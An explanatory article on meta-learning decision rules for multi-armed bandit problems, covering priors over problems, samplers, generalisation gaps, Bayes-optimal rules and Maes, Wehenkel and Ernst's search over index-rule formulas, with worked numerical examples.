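# Learning a decision rule from a sample of problems, and how well it generalises

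## The recipe and the ideas it rests on

A decision rule, also called a policy or a strategy, is a procedure that takes everything observed so far and returns the next action. People design most such rules by hand, writing down a formula and proving something about it. A rule can also come from a search. The designer specifies a probability distribution over the situations the rule will face, draws a sample of them on a computer, tries many candidate rules on the sample and keeps the one with the best average score. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and meta-reinforcement learning when the actions earn rewards. The search can find rules that nobody had thought of, but as with anything fitted to a sample, the winning rule may owe part of its score to chance.

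### A gambler with 100 coins

A gambler has 100 coins and two slot machines. Each coin buys one play, which returns one coin or nothing. Each machine has its own fixed pay-out rate, which the gambler does not know. Researchers call this problem a two-armed bandit, after the old slang for a slot machine. *Meta-Learning of Exploration/Exploitation Strategies* (Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst, 2012) states the method more plainly than any other work and uses this problem as its test case.

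Each such game, played on a new pair of machines with their own hidden rates, is a *problem* (many papers say "task"). The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one problem, here 100. A decision rule uses the history, meaning which machine took each coin so far and what came back, to choose a machine for the next coin. Two examples are "always play the left machine" and "play whichever machine has the better average so far".

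Raw winnings would be a poor score for a rule, since they depend heavily on how generous the machines are. The usual score is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action for that problem:

R = T·M − Σ rₜ

Here M is the pay-out rate of the better machine, rₜ is what the t-th coin returned, and the sum runs over all T plays. On average, regret equals the number of coins put into the worse machine times the difference between the two rates. If the rates are 0.6 and 0.4 and a rule puts 20 of its 100 coins into the worse machine, its expected regret is 20 × 0.2 = 4 coins.

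Suppose the left machine has paid on two of its first three plays and the right machine on neither of its first two. Playing left again exploits what the gambler knows, while playing right explores. Exploring probably costs a little now, but five plays don't provide much evidence, and if the right machine is better, the gambler has 95 coins left to profit from finding out. With two coins left, the same exploration would be close to worthless. A good rule therefore depends on the horizon and on the sort of machines the gambler is likely to meet.

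### The three steps

Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst, of the University of Liège, proceed as follows:

1. Model prior knowledge as a probability distribution over problems. This distribution is the *prior*. For the gambler it might make every pay-out rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, independently for each machine.
2. Choose a large *candidate set*, the collection of decision rules that the search may pick from.
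3. Search that set for the rule with the best average performance on a sample of problems drawn from the prior.

Call the prior D, and label each candidate rule with a parameter θ, which may be a single number, a list of weights or a whole formula. Let R(θ, P) stand for the expected regret of rule θ on problem P over T plays. Ideally the designer would pick the θ that minimises

J(θ) = E[ R(θ, P) ], with P drawn from D.

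The E denotes an expectation, that is, the average over every problem the prior allows, each weighted by its probability. Usually nobody can compute this. The prior covers infinitely many problems, and even for a single one the expected regret depends on how often the rule will end up playing each machine, which in general has no exact formula. So Maes and colleagues draw N *training problems* P₁, P₂ and so on from D, and minimise a mean instead:

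Ĵ(θ) = (1/N) · Σ S(θ, Pᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

S(θ, Pᵢ) is the regret that rule θ incurs when a computer simulates it on the i-th training problem. The formula is approximate in two ways. First, simulated regret is noisy, but averaging over many runs on the same problem reduces the noise. Second, the N training problems are a sample from the prior, and only drawing more problems improves that approximation.

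A small candidate set makes the ideal objective concrete. Take the rules of the form "play each machine m times, then spend all the remaining coins on the one that paid more often, tossing a coin if they tie". With 100 coins there are fifty such rules, from m = 1 to m = 50, and under the uniform prior J can be worked out exactly. The two rates lie 1/3 apart on average, so the trial period costs m/3 coins. After it, the better machine has an average rate of 2/3 and the machine the rule has picked has an average rate of (4m + 3)/(6(m + 1)), a shortfall of 1/(6(m + 1)) on each remaining coin. Together:

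J(m) = m/3 + (100 − 2m) / (6(m + 1)).

Trying each machine once gives an expected regret of 8.5 coins. Trying each six times gives the minimum, 4.1. Trying each fifty times gives 16.7, because the player never acts on what the plays revealed. With 1,000 coins, the best trial length rises to 21. Every rule in this set ignores results after the trial ends, so better rules lie outside it. The best of all possible rules under a given prior is called the *Bayes-optimal* rule.

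A rule chosen to minimise average regret can still do badly on a few kinds of problem. Maes and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants guarantees might instead look for the rule with the smallest worst-case expected regret.

### The knowledge that hand-tuning leaves unstated

Most bandit theory concerns all-purpose rules, which are proven to do well on almost any machines with bounded pay-outs as the number of plays grows large. A typical one is UCB1, which plays the machine with the higher score. A machine's score is its average pay-out so far plus a bonus of √(C·ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that machine. The bonus favours machines that have been played few times, and the constant C, usually 2, sets how strongly.

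Rules like this have constants that someone has to set. Maes and colleagues observe that researchers reporting simulation results usually set them by trial and error, on problems similar to their test problems. Those researchers are already using prior knowledge about the problems without writing it down. The three steps make this practice explicit and reproducible, and there is then no reason to limit the search to one constant in one formula.

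In a talk at the French research institute INRIA, *Learning for exploration-exploitation in reinforcement learning*, Ernst (2011) gave arguments for and against the reign of "small formulas" (the subtitle's phrase). Such formulas are well suited to mathematical analysis, take no computing time to design and require no knowledge of the problem. But practitioners seldom use the published formulas unchanged, and they often have computing time before the first decision and knowledge that the formulas ignore. Someone who knows nothing about the coming problems, or who must act at once, therefore has less to gain from searching.

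The search still requires design work. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note that people now have to build the training problems instead of writing the algorithm. They name two further drawbacks: the search uses far more data than ordinary learning, and a rule fitted to one family of problems may generalise less well outside it. They give the example of a robot cook. Practising across a distribution of kitchens takes a lot of data, but the robot does it only once and then adapts quickly to each new home. The method is therefore most useful when new problems keep arriving.

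### Two levels of learning

Learning happens at two levels. Within one game, the gambler's rule adapts to the two machines as they pay out, and this adaptation starts over in the next game. Across games, the search changes the rule itself. Beck and colleagues call the lower level adaptation, or the inner loop, and the upper level *meta-training*, or the outer loop. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction, with the inner loop working over the examples of one task and the outer loop over the set of tasks.

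In the fifty-rule set above, meta-training selects m = 6. The inner loop then determines whether the rule commits to the left or the right machine, and the choice varies from game to game although the rule stays the same. Designers must also decide which part of the inner loop counts towards the score. For the gambler, every coin counts from the first. Beck and colleagues point out that other applications allow a practice period in which poor results don't count, and the search then favours rules that take more risks early on.

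Ordinary supervised learning has one level fewer than meta-learning. A program that tells cats from dogs learns from a sample of labelled pictures, and its developers test it on pictures they kept back. As Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) explain in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, this test doesn't show whether the program could tell cats from horses. In meta-learning, designers sample whole problems and keep some back for the test. Telling cats from dogs may be a training problem, for example, and telling cats from horses a test problem.

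*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011, the online copy of a paper from 2000) gave this arrangement a general mathematical form. A distribution Q generates problems, and each problem is itself a distribution that generates examples. The learner receives n problems with m examples of each. The two-stage sampling is the same as in the work of Maes and colleagues, but they select a single rule for acting, while Baxter's learner selects a set of hypotheses that should contain a good answer to any new problem from Q.

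A large amount of data can therefore still be a small sample. Maes and colleagues use 100 training problems and simulate each one 100 times, so scoring a single candidate takes 10,000 games, but those games cover only 100 problems drawn from the prior. Learning a rule also differs from learning from labelled pictures because the rule's own choices determine what data it gets, since a coin spent on the left machine reveals nothing about the right one.

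### Where the idea came from

The prior is the older half of the recipe. Wald, Wolfowitz, Bellman and others developed Bayesian decision theory in the middle of the twentieth century. According to the survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Bellman was the first to put the two-machine game into this framework, in 1956. In his version, the gambler already knows one machine's rate and plays for ever, with later rewards counting for less. Working backwards through the possible states of knowledge gives the best rule directly from the prior, without sampling any training problems.

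That approach remains attractive for two reasons given in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015). It handles exploration and exploitation together, based on what the learner is still uncertain about, and it incorporates prior knowledge in a principled way. Its weakness is the amount of computation it requires. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea of treating an unknown environment as something hidden from the decision-maker back to Feldbaum's dual control theory of 1960, and notes that Feldbaum already considered the exact solution possible in principle but usually impractical. A search over candidates gives up exactness to make the computation feasible.

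The sampling half of the recipe came from machine learning, where Baxter wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject in 1995. Two papers from the same period are cited here by the dates of their online copies. *Learning Model Bias* (2019) contains the central result, which is that a learner sampling enough examples from enough problems can find a bias, meaning a built-in preference among hypotheses, that suits the whole family of problems. Baxter's *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) describes the practical aim as learning the useful features of the data instead of guessing them.

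Ernst's talk of November 2011 combined the two halves in a four-step recipe for exploring and exploiting, with the choice of a performance measure as a separate step. The conference paper behind the talk, Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst's *Learning to Play K-armed Bandit Problems*, followed in February 2012, and a fuller version with three steps came later that year. The candidate rules were formulas for scoring the machines, and the winners beat the standard all-purpose rules when the number of plays matched the number used in training.

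In November 2016 two teams independently replaced the formulas with recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, began with the gambler's case of two machines, uniform rates and 100 plays. The network takes in its last action and the reward, and training adjusts its weights over many games. The weights are then frozen, and only the memory adapts to each new pair of machines. Duan and colleagues, the other team, call the learning in the weights "slow" and the learning in the memory "fast". Training requires a way of drawing problems from the prior, but no formula for it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) recast such networks in Bayesian terms, as near-optimal strategies for the prior from which their training problems were drawn.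 *When Greedy Wins* (2025) uses the same set-up with a large language model as the rule, trained on sampled bandit problems.

Slot machines are the simplest use of the recipe, and planning is a more complex one. In planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. Experts normally fix its search settings by hand, such as how often to try a random branch, when to wander, and how long to stay in one region. Gomoluch, Alrajeh and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Search Policies for Classical Planning*, trained small networks to adjust six such settings while the search runs. In each round they scored 50 candidate networks on 20 newly generated planning problems, then shifted the next round's candidates towards the best ten. On problems not used in training, from five domains that included lifts and car parking, the learned policies scored 47.4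 in total, against 42.0 for the best fixed routine.

### Two ways to be disappointed

The rule that wins the search may do worse in use because the sample of problems is finite. Suppose the designer of the fifty-rule search draws only five training problems, and in all five one machine pays 95% of the time and the other 5%. The search then picks a trial of two plays per machine, which has an expected regret of 2.4 coins on those problems. On *fresh problems*, new draws from the same uniform prior, that rule loses 6.0 coins on average, whereas m = 6 would lose 4.1. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a rule's average performance on its training problems and on fresh ones, here 3.6 coins, and it would shrink with more training problems.

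They would not correct a wrong prior. If the machines in the actual casino pay out on at most one play in fifty, the twelve trial plays of the m = 6 rule will return nothing in more than three games out of four. In those games the rule will choose a machine by tossing a coin. This is *prior mismatch*, a difference between the distribution the designer assumed and the one the rule is used on.

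## Writing prior knowledge as a distribution over problems

Before the search can start, the designer has to turn beliefs about the coming problems into a *sampler*, a program that returns a new problem each time it runs. The distribution it draws from is the prior. For the gambler, the sampler needs only two calls to a random-number generator, one for each machine's pay-out rate. Frequent problems weigh heavily in the average score, rare ones barely affect it, and problems that the sampler cannot produce have no influence on the search.

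### Four ways to build a sampler

The simplest sampler fixes the form of the problem and draws only its numbers at random. For a pay-out rate p, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α + β), and it narrows as α + β grows. Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior of the earlier examples. Beta(2,2) has the same mean, one half, but puts more weight on rates near it. A designer who thinks the left machine is probably better can draw its rate from Beta(2,1) and the other machine's from Beta(1,2). Updating is also easy. If a machine's rate has the prior Beta(α, β), and the machine then pays on s plays and fails on f, the distribution of its rate given those results (the *posterior*) is Beta(α + s, β + f). The assumptions of such a family are easy to read, and in small cases one can compute the best possible rule and check the search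 against it. But real problems often have structure that a few numbers can't describe.

A procedural generator builds each problem through a series of random choices. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) uses generators to produce sequences of coin tosses in which the coin changes without warning. One generator puts a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half, then repeats the procedure on each half, and on the halves of those. Each resulting segment gets its own coin, with a bias drawn from Beta(½,½).

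Generators for whole tables of data are more elaborate. *Prior-data fitted networks for variable selection* (2026) trains networks on artificial data sets to pick out the columns that matter for predicting an outcome. One branch of its generator draws a random graph linking observed and hidden variables, then computes each variable from its parents in the graph. The noise can take any of five forms, and the outcome is continuous in 70% of the data sets and yes-or-no in the rest. Training only requires simulating data from the generator, so nobody has to write down the probability of a particular table. But it's hard to tell from the code what prior belief the generator expresses, and any constant the programmer fixes is treated as certain. The generator in *ProximalFM* (2026), which trains networks to estimate causal effects when some causes are hidden, therefore redraws many of its settings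 for each data set, including the noise scale and the depth of the mechanisms.

Sometimes the artificial problems look nothing like the real ones. Sharaf and Daumé (2019), in *Meta-Learning for Contextual Bandit Exploration*, trained a rule called Mêlée for *contextual bandits*, in which each choice comes with a description of the situation, as when a news site picks an article for a particular visitor. They trained it on 82 artificial data sets of 3,000 points in the plane. Each class fills a rectangle, and the overlap between rectangles is set so that the best possible classifier has an error rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5.

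This can work because Mêlée's exploration rule receives only the confidence of a classifier trained on the history so far, the time step, and the counts and average rewards of the actions, not the description itself. These inputs mean the same thing for rectangles as for medical records. Sharaf and Daumé tested the rule on 300 real classification data sets, which they turned into bandit problems by revealing only the reward of the chosen action. The rule did significantly better than the strongest standard method on 147 data sets and significantly worse on 124, with no clear difference on the other 29. This advantage is modest, and calibrating the classifier required 30 fully labelled examples from each new problem, but the result is still notable because the rule was trained entirely on rectangles.

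The fourth option is to resample past problems. Networks that predict a missing column in a table can train this way, and *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) names three that use real tables: TabDPT, ConTextTab and RealTabPFN. According to the paper, most developers prefer synthetic tables because real ones are difficult to collect in sufficient number and variety. Real data suit prediction because a prediction can be scored using only the recorded outcome. Scoring a decision rule also requires knowing what the other actions would have earned. A shop's records, for example, show its sales at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. Sharaf and Daumé point to a partial solution, which is to use fully labelled classification data sets, where the right answer is recorded and a simulator can score any choice. Resampling past problems requires the least modelling of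 the four options, but the number of past problems is fixed.

### The horizon, the noise and the number of actions

A problem is defined by the number of machines and the number of plays as well as the pay-out rates. Maes and colleagues fix both numbers before the search begins, which amounts to a prior that is certain about them. If the designer knows them, this is an advantage, because the search can tailor the rule to exactly 100 coins. Otherwise the sampler should draw them too. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) accordingly define the prior over pairs of a problem and an amount of data. In the variable-selection generator, the number of rows ranges from 16 to 1,024.

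How the sampler draws data set sizes affects where the trained network makes errors. Hülskamp and colleagues compared networks with a near-exact Bayesian calculation and found that the small remaining errors appeared on small data sets when every size was equally likely, and on large ones when the sampler favoured small sizes. Lengths outside the training range are riskier. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 tosses and ran them on sequences of up to 4,096. The predictions got worse as the sequences grew longer, although they didn't break down.

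Noise matters just as much, because it determines how much weight the rule should give a single result. If the sampler produced only machines that always pay or never pay, the search would find a rule that plays each machine once and then never revises its choice, which would work very badly on ordinary machines. This is why Mêlée's training data includes error rates between 0 and 0.5. The variable-selection generator likewise varies the share of each variable's variation that its parents explain, from 5% to 95%.

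The designer can also build an attitude to risk into the sampler. A rule that does well on average may still fail badly on some problems, so Ortega and colleagues suggest changing the prior in response to the rule's performance. For instance, a cautious designer could draw more of the problems on which the rule has done badly. The probabilities then reflect the designer's caution as well as the problems they expect to meet.

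### What the average score asks for

Suppose that the job is only to estimate a machine's pay-out rate p from three plays. The computer draws p from the prior and simulates the plays, which give data x. A candidate F returns an estimate F(x), and its score is the squared error, averaged over everything the sampler can produce:

J(F) = E[ (F(x) − p)² ].

Now sort the simulated problems by their data. In one group the machine paid on two plays out of three. Their true rates differ, but F receives the same data in every case and has to return the same number. Let m(x) be the average of the true rates in the group with data x. This is the *posterior mean*. Within that group,

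E[ (F(x) − p)² | x ] = Var(p | x) + (F(x) − m(x))².

The first term does not depend on F, and the second is zero only when F(x) = m(x). If the candidate set is unrestricted, F's value for each group can be chosen independently, so a single candidate can make the second term zero for every group. The minimiser of the average squared error is therefore the posterior mean. Li and Yang (2026) build their method in *Learning to Infer* on this fact, and state that the error of any other estimator F exceeds the minimum by exactly the average of (F(x) − m(x))².

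With the uniform prior and two wins in three plays, the posterior is Beta(3,2), and the best estimate is its mean, 3/5, rather than the observed 2/3. Over all possible results of three plays, the mean squared error is 1/18 for the observed proportion and 1/30 for the posterior mean. The posterior mean is more accurate on average for machines drawn from this prior because it pulls extreme results towards the middle.

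Changing the score changes the Bayesian answer. Li and Yang show that with a score based on the logarithm of the predicted probability, the best candidate returns posterior probabilities when choosing among several models. When predicting the next observation, the best candidate under the same score returns the posterior predictive distribution, a forecast that averages over all problems according to how well they fit the data. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that no other predictor does as well, except those that differ from it only on data with probability zero under the prior.

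Decisions bring a complication, since early actions influence which histories occur later. The remedy is to work backwards from the last play. Let V_k(h) be the highest expected reward obtainable from the last k plays after the history h, with V_0(h) = 0. Then

V_k(h) = max over actions a of { E[ r | h, a ] + E[ V_{k−1}(h′) | h, a ] },

where r is the next reward and h′ is the history extended by a and r. Both expectations average over the problems that could have produced h, weighted by their posterior probabilities. An unrestricted candidate set contains the rule that takes the maximising action after every history. No other rule earns more on average under the prior, and because the first term of the regret, T·M, is the same for every rule, none has lower average regret. The rule that minimises J is thus the Bayes-optimal rule.

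A computer can carry out this calculation for two machines and 100 coins. Only the numbers of wins and losses on each machine matter, and there are about 4.6 million combinations of these. With ten machines there are about 3 × 10²², so a search over candidates becomes attractive.

### One known machine and one unknown

An example with two machines and two coins shows what the Bayes-optimal rule depends on. One machine is known to pay with probability 0.55. The other pays with an unknown probability that has a Beta(1,1) prior, with mean 0.5.

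With one play left, the known machine is the better choice, 0.55 against 0.5. With two plays left, using the known machine twice earns 1.100 on average. Trying the unknown machine first earns 0.5 on that play. Half the time it pays, its posterior mean rises to 2/3, and the player stays with it. Otherwise its mean falls to 1/3 and the player goes back to the known machine. The total is

0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108,

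so the machine with the lower mean is the right first choice.

Now give the unknown machine the prior Beta(2,2). The mean is still 0.5, but a win raises it only to 3/5. Trying it first earns 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.075, and the known machine wins again. The same backward calculation covers a third play:

| Plays left | Known machine throughout | Unknown first, prior Beta(1,1) | Unknown first, prior Beta(2,2) |
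|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.108 | 1.075 |
| 3 | 1.650 | 1.725 | 1.660 |

(After the first play, the figures for the unknown machine assume the best possible continuation.)

So the narrower prior delays exploration by one play but doesn't rule it out. A longer horizon favours exploring, as in the gambler's game, and the prior's spread matters because a single result moves a vague belief further than a firm one. A machine that pays either always or never, with even odds, also has a mean of 0.5, and trying it first with two plays left earns 1.275 on average. If the machine's rate is known to be exactly 0.5, it is never worth trying. A designer who matches the prior's mean to the average pay-out in past records but chooses its spread for convenience has therefore set the most important part of the rule arbitrarily.

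The differences can also be tiny. Someone comparing the two rules by their raw winnings would need about 60,000 simulated games of each before the gap between 1.108 and 1.100 was twice its standard error.

### Bayesian behaviour without a posterior

Ortega and colleagues explain why a network trained by such a search ends up acting like a Bayesian calculation, even though nothing in the search computes a posterior.

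Their argument begins with prediction. The sampler draws a hidden problem θ, such as the bias of a coin, and generates observations from it. The network receives the observations but never θ. Take all the training sequences that begin heads, tails, heads. They come from many different coins, and coins that tend to produce this opening are over-represented among them in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. The next toss in these sequences, averaged over the group, follows

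P(next | past) = Σ P(next | θ, past) · P(θ | past), summed over all θ,

which is the posterior predictive distribution. In their phrase, the samples are "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". The network only has to fit the frequencies of what comes next, which is ordinary curve fitting, and the averaging over hidden problems has already happened in the data. Researchers call this *amortised* inference, because meta-training pays for the calculation in advance and each new problem then costs very little.

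The network does have to remember something about earlier tosses. Genewein and colleagues proved that a predictor whose forecasts ignore earlier observations cannot in general match the Bayesian one, however flexible it is otherwise. For a coin with a uniform prior, the network only needs to remember the counts of heads and tails. After t tosses with H heads, the best forecast of another head is (H + 1)/(t + 2), so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same internal state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, with 20 memory cells, on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted the two main directions of variation in its memory, the states formed a lattice closely resembling the grid of counts from the theory.

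For prediction, the extra loss from giving the true problem a low prior probability is also bounded. Over a whole sequence, the Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor given θ from the start by at most log(1/P(θ)). If the prior gives a problem a probability of one in a thousand, the excess is at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence is. This favours including unlikely problems in the sampler, since they add little loss, whereas the bound is infinite for a problem with probability zero. No comparable bound holds for a rule that chooses actions. In the two-coin game with the Beta(2,2) prior, the best rule never tries the unknown machine, so it gets no evidence about whether that machine is good.

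Decisions add a further difficulty, because nobody can supply the Bayes-optimal actions for the network to copy. The sampler draws the hidden rates, so the better machine is always known during training, and the network could learn to predict it. Ortega and colleagues show that this yields a different rule, *Thompson sampling*, which plays each machine with the probability that it is the better one given the history. In the game above, the unknown machine with the uniform prior has a 45% chance of beating 0.55, so a Thompson sampler would try it 45% of the time even with the last coin, when the Bayes-optimal rule never would. To get the Bayes-optimal rule, training has to use the rewards themselves and improve the policy gradually while the network learns. Ortega and colleagues start from random actions and slowly make the choices less random.

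As Genewein and colleagues explain, all this holds only if the candidate set contains the Bayes-optimal rule, or something very close to it, and the search finds it. Experiments are needed to tell whether real training meets both conditions.

### Comparing trained networks with the known optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose 14 families of problems for which the best rule is known from theory. Ten involved predicting coin tosses, three-way categories, waiting times or bell-curve measurements. The other four were two-machine bandits with win-or-lose or bell-curve rewards. Each problem lasted 20 steps. For each family, they trained ten recurrent networks from different random starting weights and evaluated them on 500 problems.

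The researchers first compared behaviour. In the prediction problems, they gave the network and the Bayesian formula the same observations and measured how far apart the forecasts were at each step. In the bandit problems, several different rules can be equally good, so they compared the rewards earned instead. On both measures the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. The ten runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. For the bandits, the benchmark was a classical method that ranks the machines by *Gittins indices*. This method is proven optimal for games that never end, so in a 20-step game it is strictly speaking an approximation.

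Two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal structure. They used a definition from computer science, in which one machine *simulates* another if every state of the second has a counterpart in the first that changes in step with it and produces the same outputs. They trained a small extra network to translate the states of one system into states of the other, then checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs.

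When the researchers translated the network's memory into the win-and-loss counts of the Bayesian rule, the rule gave nearly the same outputs as the network. Translating counts into network memory was less reliable, probably because the network stores more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states, and the training objective doesn't penalise this redundancy. The match in outputs is stronger evidence than the match in states. On the bandit problems, even untrained networks had states that matched the Bayesian ones fairly well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state.

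The result therefore strongly supports the claim about behaviour, and supports the claim about mechanism with a qualification. The test requires the exact answer, so it can only use problems with short horizons and a few hidden numbers.

Genewein and colleagues later extended the test to harder cases, using their changing coins. The predictor has to infer both when the coin changed and its new bias. Exact Bayesian predictors exist for these coins but take some ingenuity to derive. The best training run of almost every network type came close to the optimum, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error on the midpoint-splitting generator. On another generator, every run of every type matched the exact method almost perfectly.

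Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the structural comparison in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* and found a problem on which ordinary training fails. On the standard two-machine bandit, plain recurrent networks again played almost optimally without forming compact internal states. The "oracle bandit" has eleven machines. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays 1 or less, but its pay-out encodes the number of the good machine, so that 0.3 means machine 3. The best rule plays the eleventh machine once and then collects 5 on every turn. This rule has the highest average score, as the best rule does on every problem, but the search failed to find it when training plain networks. Playing the eleventh machine only loses reward for a rule that cannot yet read the code, so the rewards do little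 to guide the search towards the best rule. Networks with an added module, trained to predict the next observation and reward, did learn it.

Rare inputs contribute little to the average error that training minimises, so a network can remain inaccurate on them. Hülskamp and colleagues found that large networks for tabular data track the exact Bayesian forecast closely, and that the remaining error is concentrated on a small share of inputs, plausibly those that are rare under the prior. Separately trained copies of one network disagreed on 9.1% of predictions for real data sets, and far more training data reduced this only to 7.6%. Averaging the forecasts of several copies helped more than adding data.

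Data seen during use can't always make up for a poorly chosen sampler either. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained networks on coins with uniformly random biases, then looked for a sequence to feed in before the tosses that would adapt the networks to a new source. They found one that worked for a single coin with bias 0.2, but none that worked for an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. The network treats the sequence as evidence about one coin, which narrows its belief towards a single bias, so no sequence can make it expect either 0.2 or 0.8 and nothing in between. Further training that changes the weights could solve the problem.

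## A worked example: learning to play two-armed bandits

Maes and colleagues applied the whole recipe to the gambler's problem, using candidate rules far simpler than neural networks. They used the same prior as the earlier examples, in which two win-or-lose machines have independent win rates, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The researchers ran separate searches for games of 10, 100 and 1,000 plays. Each search used 100 training problems, and they then tested the winning rule on 10,000 new ones. They simulated every problem 100 times, so a rule's final score is based on a million games. For comparison, a gambler who chooses between the arms by tossing a coin before every play loses 16.7 coins on average in a game of 100 plays.

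### Index rules

All the candidates are *index rules*, which start by playing each machine once. Before each later play, an index rule computes a score, the index, for each machine from that machine's own results and the total number of plays so far. It then plays the machine with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. One machine's score can't depend on how often the other has paid. This restriction probably excludes the Bayes-optimal rule, but it reduces the search for a strategy to a search for one function of a few numbers.

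The standard example is UCB1, from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002). It scores each machine as a + √(C·ln t / n), where a is the machine's average pay-out, n is its number of plays, t is the total number of plays and C is normally 2. Cesa-Bianchi explains in the lecture slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that the second term is the size of a one-sided confidence interval for the machine's true rate. The score is therefore an optimistic estimate that the true rate very probably doesn't exceed.

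Suppose that after 50 plays the left machine has paid out on 24 of 40 and the right one on 3 of 10. With C = 2 the scores are 1.04 and 1.18, so UCB1 plays the right machine. With C = 0.173 the scores are 0.73 and 0.56, so it plays the left.

The large default makes more sense in long games. Cesa-Bianchi's slides give an upper bound on the regret after T plays of K machines, (8K/Δ)·ln T + 5K, where Δ is the difference between the two best rates. For two machines with rates 0.6 and 0.4, the bound is 378 coins after 100 plays, although no rule can lose more than 0.2 coins per play, or 20 in total. The bound drops below that limit only after about 3,300 plays. A rule with this guarantee may still be far from the best choice for a short game.

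UCB1-Tuned, from the same 2002 paper, has no constant to set. Its bonus is √((ln t / n)·min(¼, V)), where V is an estimate of the variance of the machine's pay-outs plus a margin of √(2·ln t / n). The cap of ¼ is the largest variance that a win-or-lose pay-out can have. The margin alone exceeds ¼ whenever n is below 32·ln t, which is always true in a game of 100 plays. The cap therefore always applies at the two shorter horizons, where UCB1-Tuned is the same as UCB1 with C = ¼.

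### Sixteen or eighty-one weights

In the first candidate set, the index is a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe a machine's history. Maes and colleagues start from four quantities: √(ln t), 1/√n, the average a, and the standard deviation s of the machine's pay-outs. They then multiply these together in every combination:

index = Σ w · (√(ln t))^i · (1/√n)^j · a^k · s^l

Each exponent runs from 0 to P, and every combination of exponents has its own weight w. With P = 1 there are 2⁴ = 16 weights, and with P = 2 there are 3⁴ = 81. A larger set of features can express more strategies, but it makes good weights harder to find.

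UCB1 belongs to this set for every value of C. It has a weight of 1 on a, a weight of √C on the product of √(ln t) and 1/√n, and a weight of zero on every other feature. So the best weights under the prior are at least as good as the best-tuned UCB1, although a search on a finite sample might not find them. Different weights can give the same rule. The features 1 and √(ln t) have the same value for both machines, so their weights never affect a choice, and doubling all the weights leaves the rule unchanged.

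Following the slope of the average score, as neural-network training does, would not work well here. An index rule only looks at which score is higher. A small change in the weights may alter no choice at all, or it may flip one early choice and send the rest of the game down a different path. The simulated regret is also noisy. Maes and colleagues therefore use a method that needs no slopes, called the cross-entropy method or an *estimation of distribution algorithm*. It keeps a bell curve for each weight, which describes where good values seem to lie:

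1. Start every weight's bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw a population of candidates by sampling each weight from its own curve. The population has eight candidates per weight and never fewer than 40, which makes 128 candidates for the 16-weight rule and 648 for the 81-weight rule.
3. Score each candidate by its average regret on the 100 training problems.
4. Keep the best quarter, which is 32 or 162 candidates.
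5. Give each weight a new bell curve, with the mean and variance of that weight among the survivors.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 100 rounds, then return the candidate with the lowest regret seen in any round.

If most of the survivors have a positive weight on the average pay-out, the next round's curve for that weight moves upwards. The curves narrow as the survivors become more alike. The method worked well even though it treats each weight separately and so can't record that two weights work well only in combination.

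For the 16-weight rule, 100 rounds require 128 million simulated games. On ten processor cores, these took one hour for games of 100 plays and ten hours for games of 1,000, but a tenth of that time was enough to find rules close to the best ones. In Maes and colleagues' earlier conference paper, which introduced this search, the best of the 128 random sets of weights in the first round had lower regret than UCB1-Tuned at horizon 100. This was true on fresh problems as well as on the training problems, where learned rules do slightly better. Good rules can't be very rare in this candidate set if 128 random draws include one.

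### Formulas of at most seven symbols

A rule with 81 weights is hard to read, so the second candidate set consists of short formulas, which people can interpret and analyse. A formula may use the variables a, s, n and t and the constants 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, combined by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum or maximum. It may also apply a square root, logarithm, absolute value, change of sign or reciprocal.

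The length of a formula is the number of symbols in it, counting each variable, constant and operation. For example, a + 2/n has five symbols. UCB1 with C = 2 has nine, so the limit of seven excludes it. With C = 1 it has exactly seven, because the constant and the multiplication by it are no longer needed. About 33.5 million formulas are within the limit.

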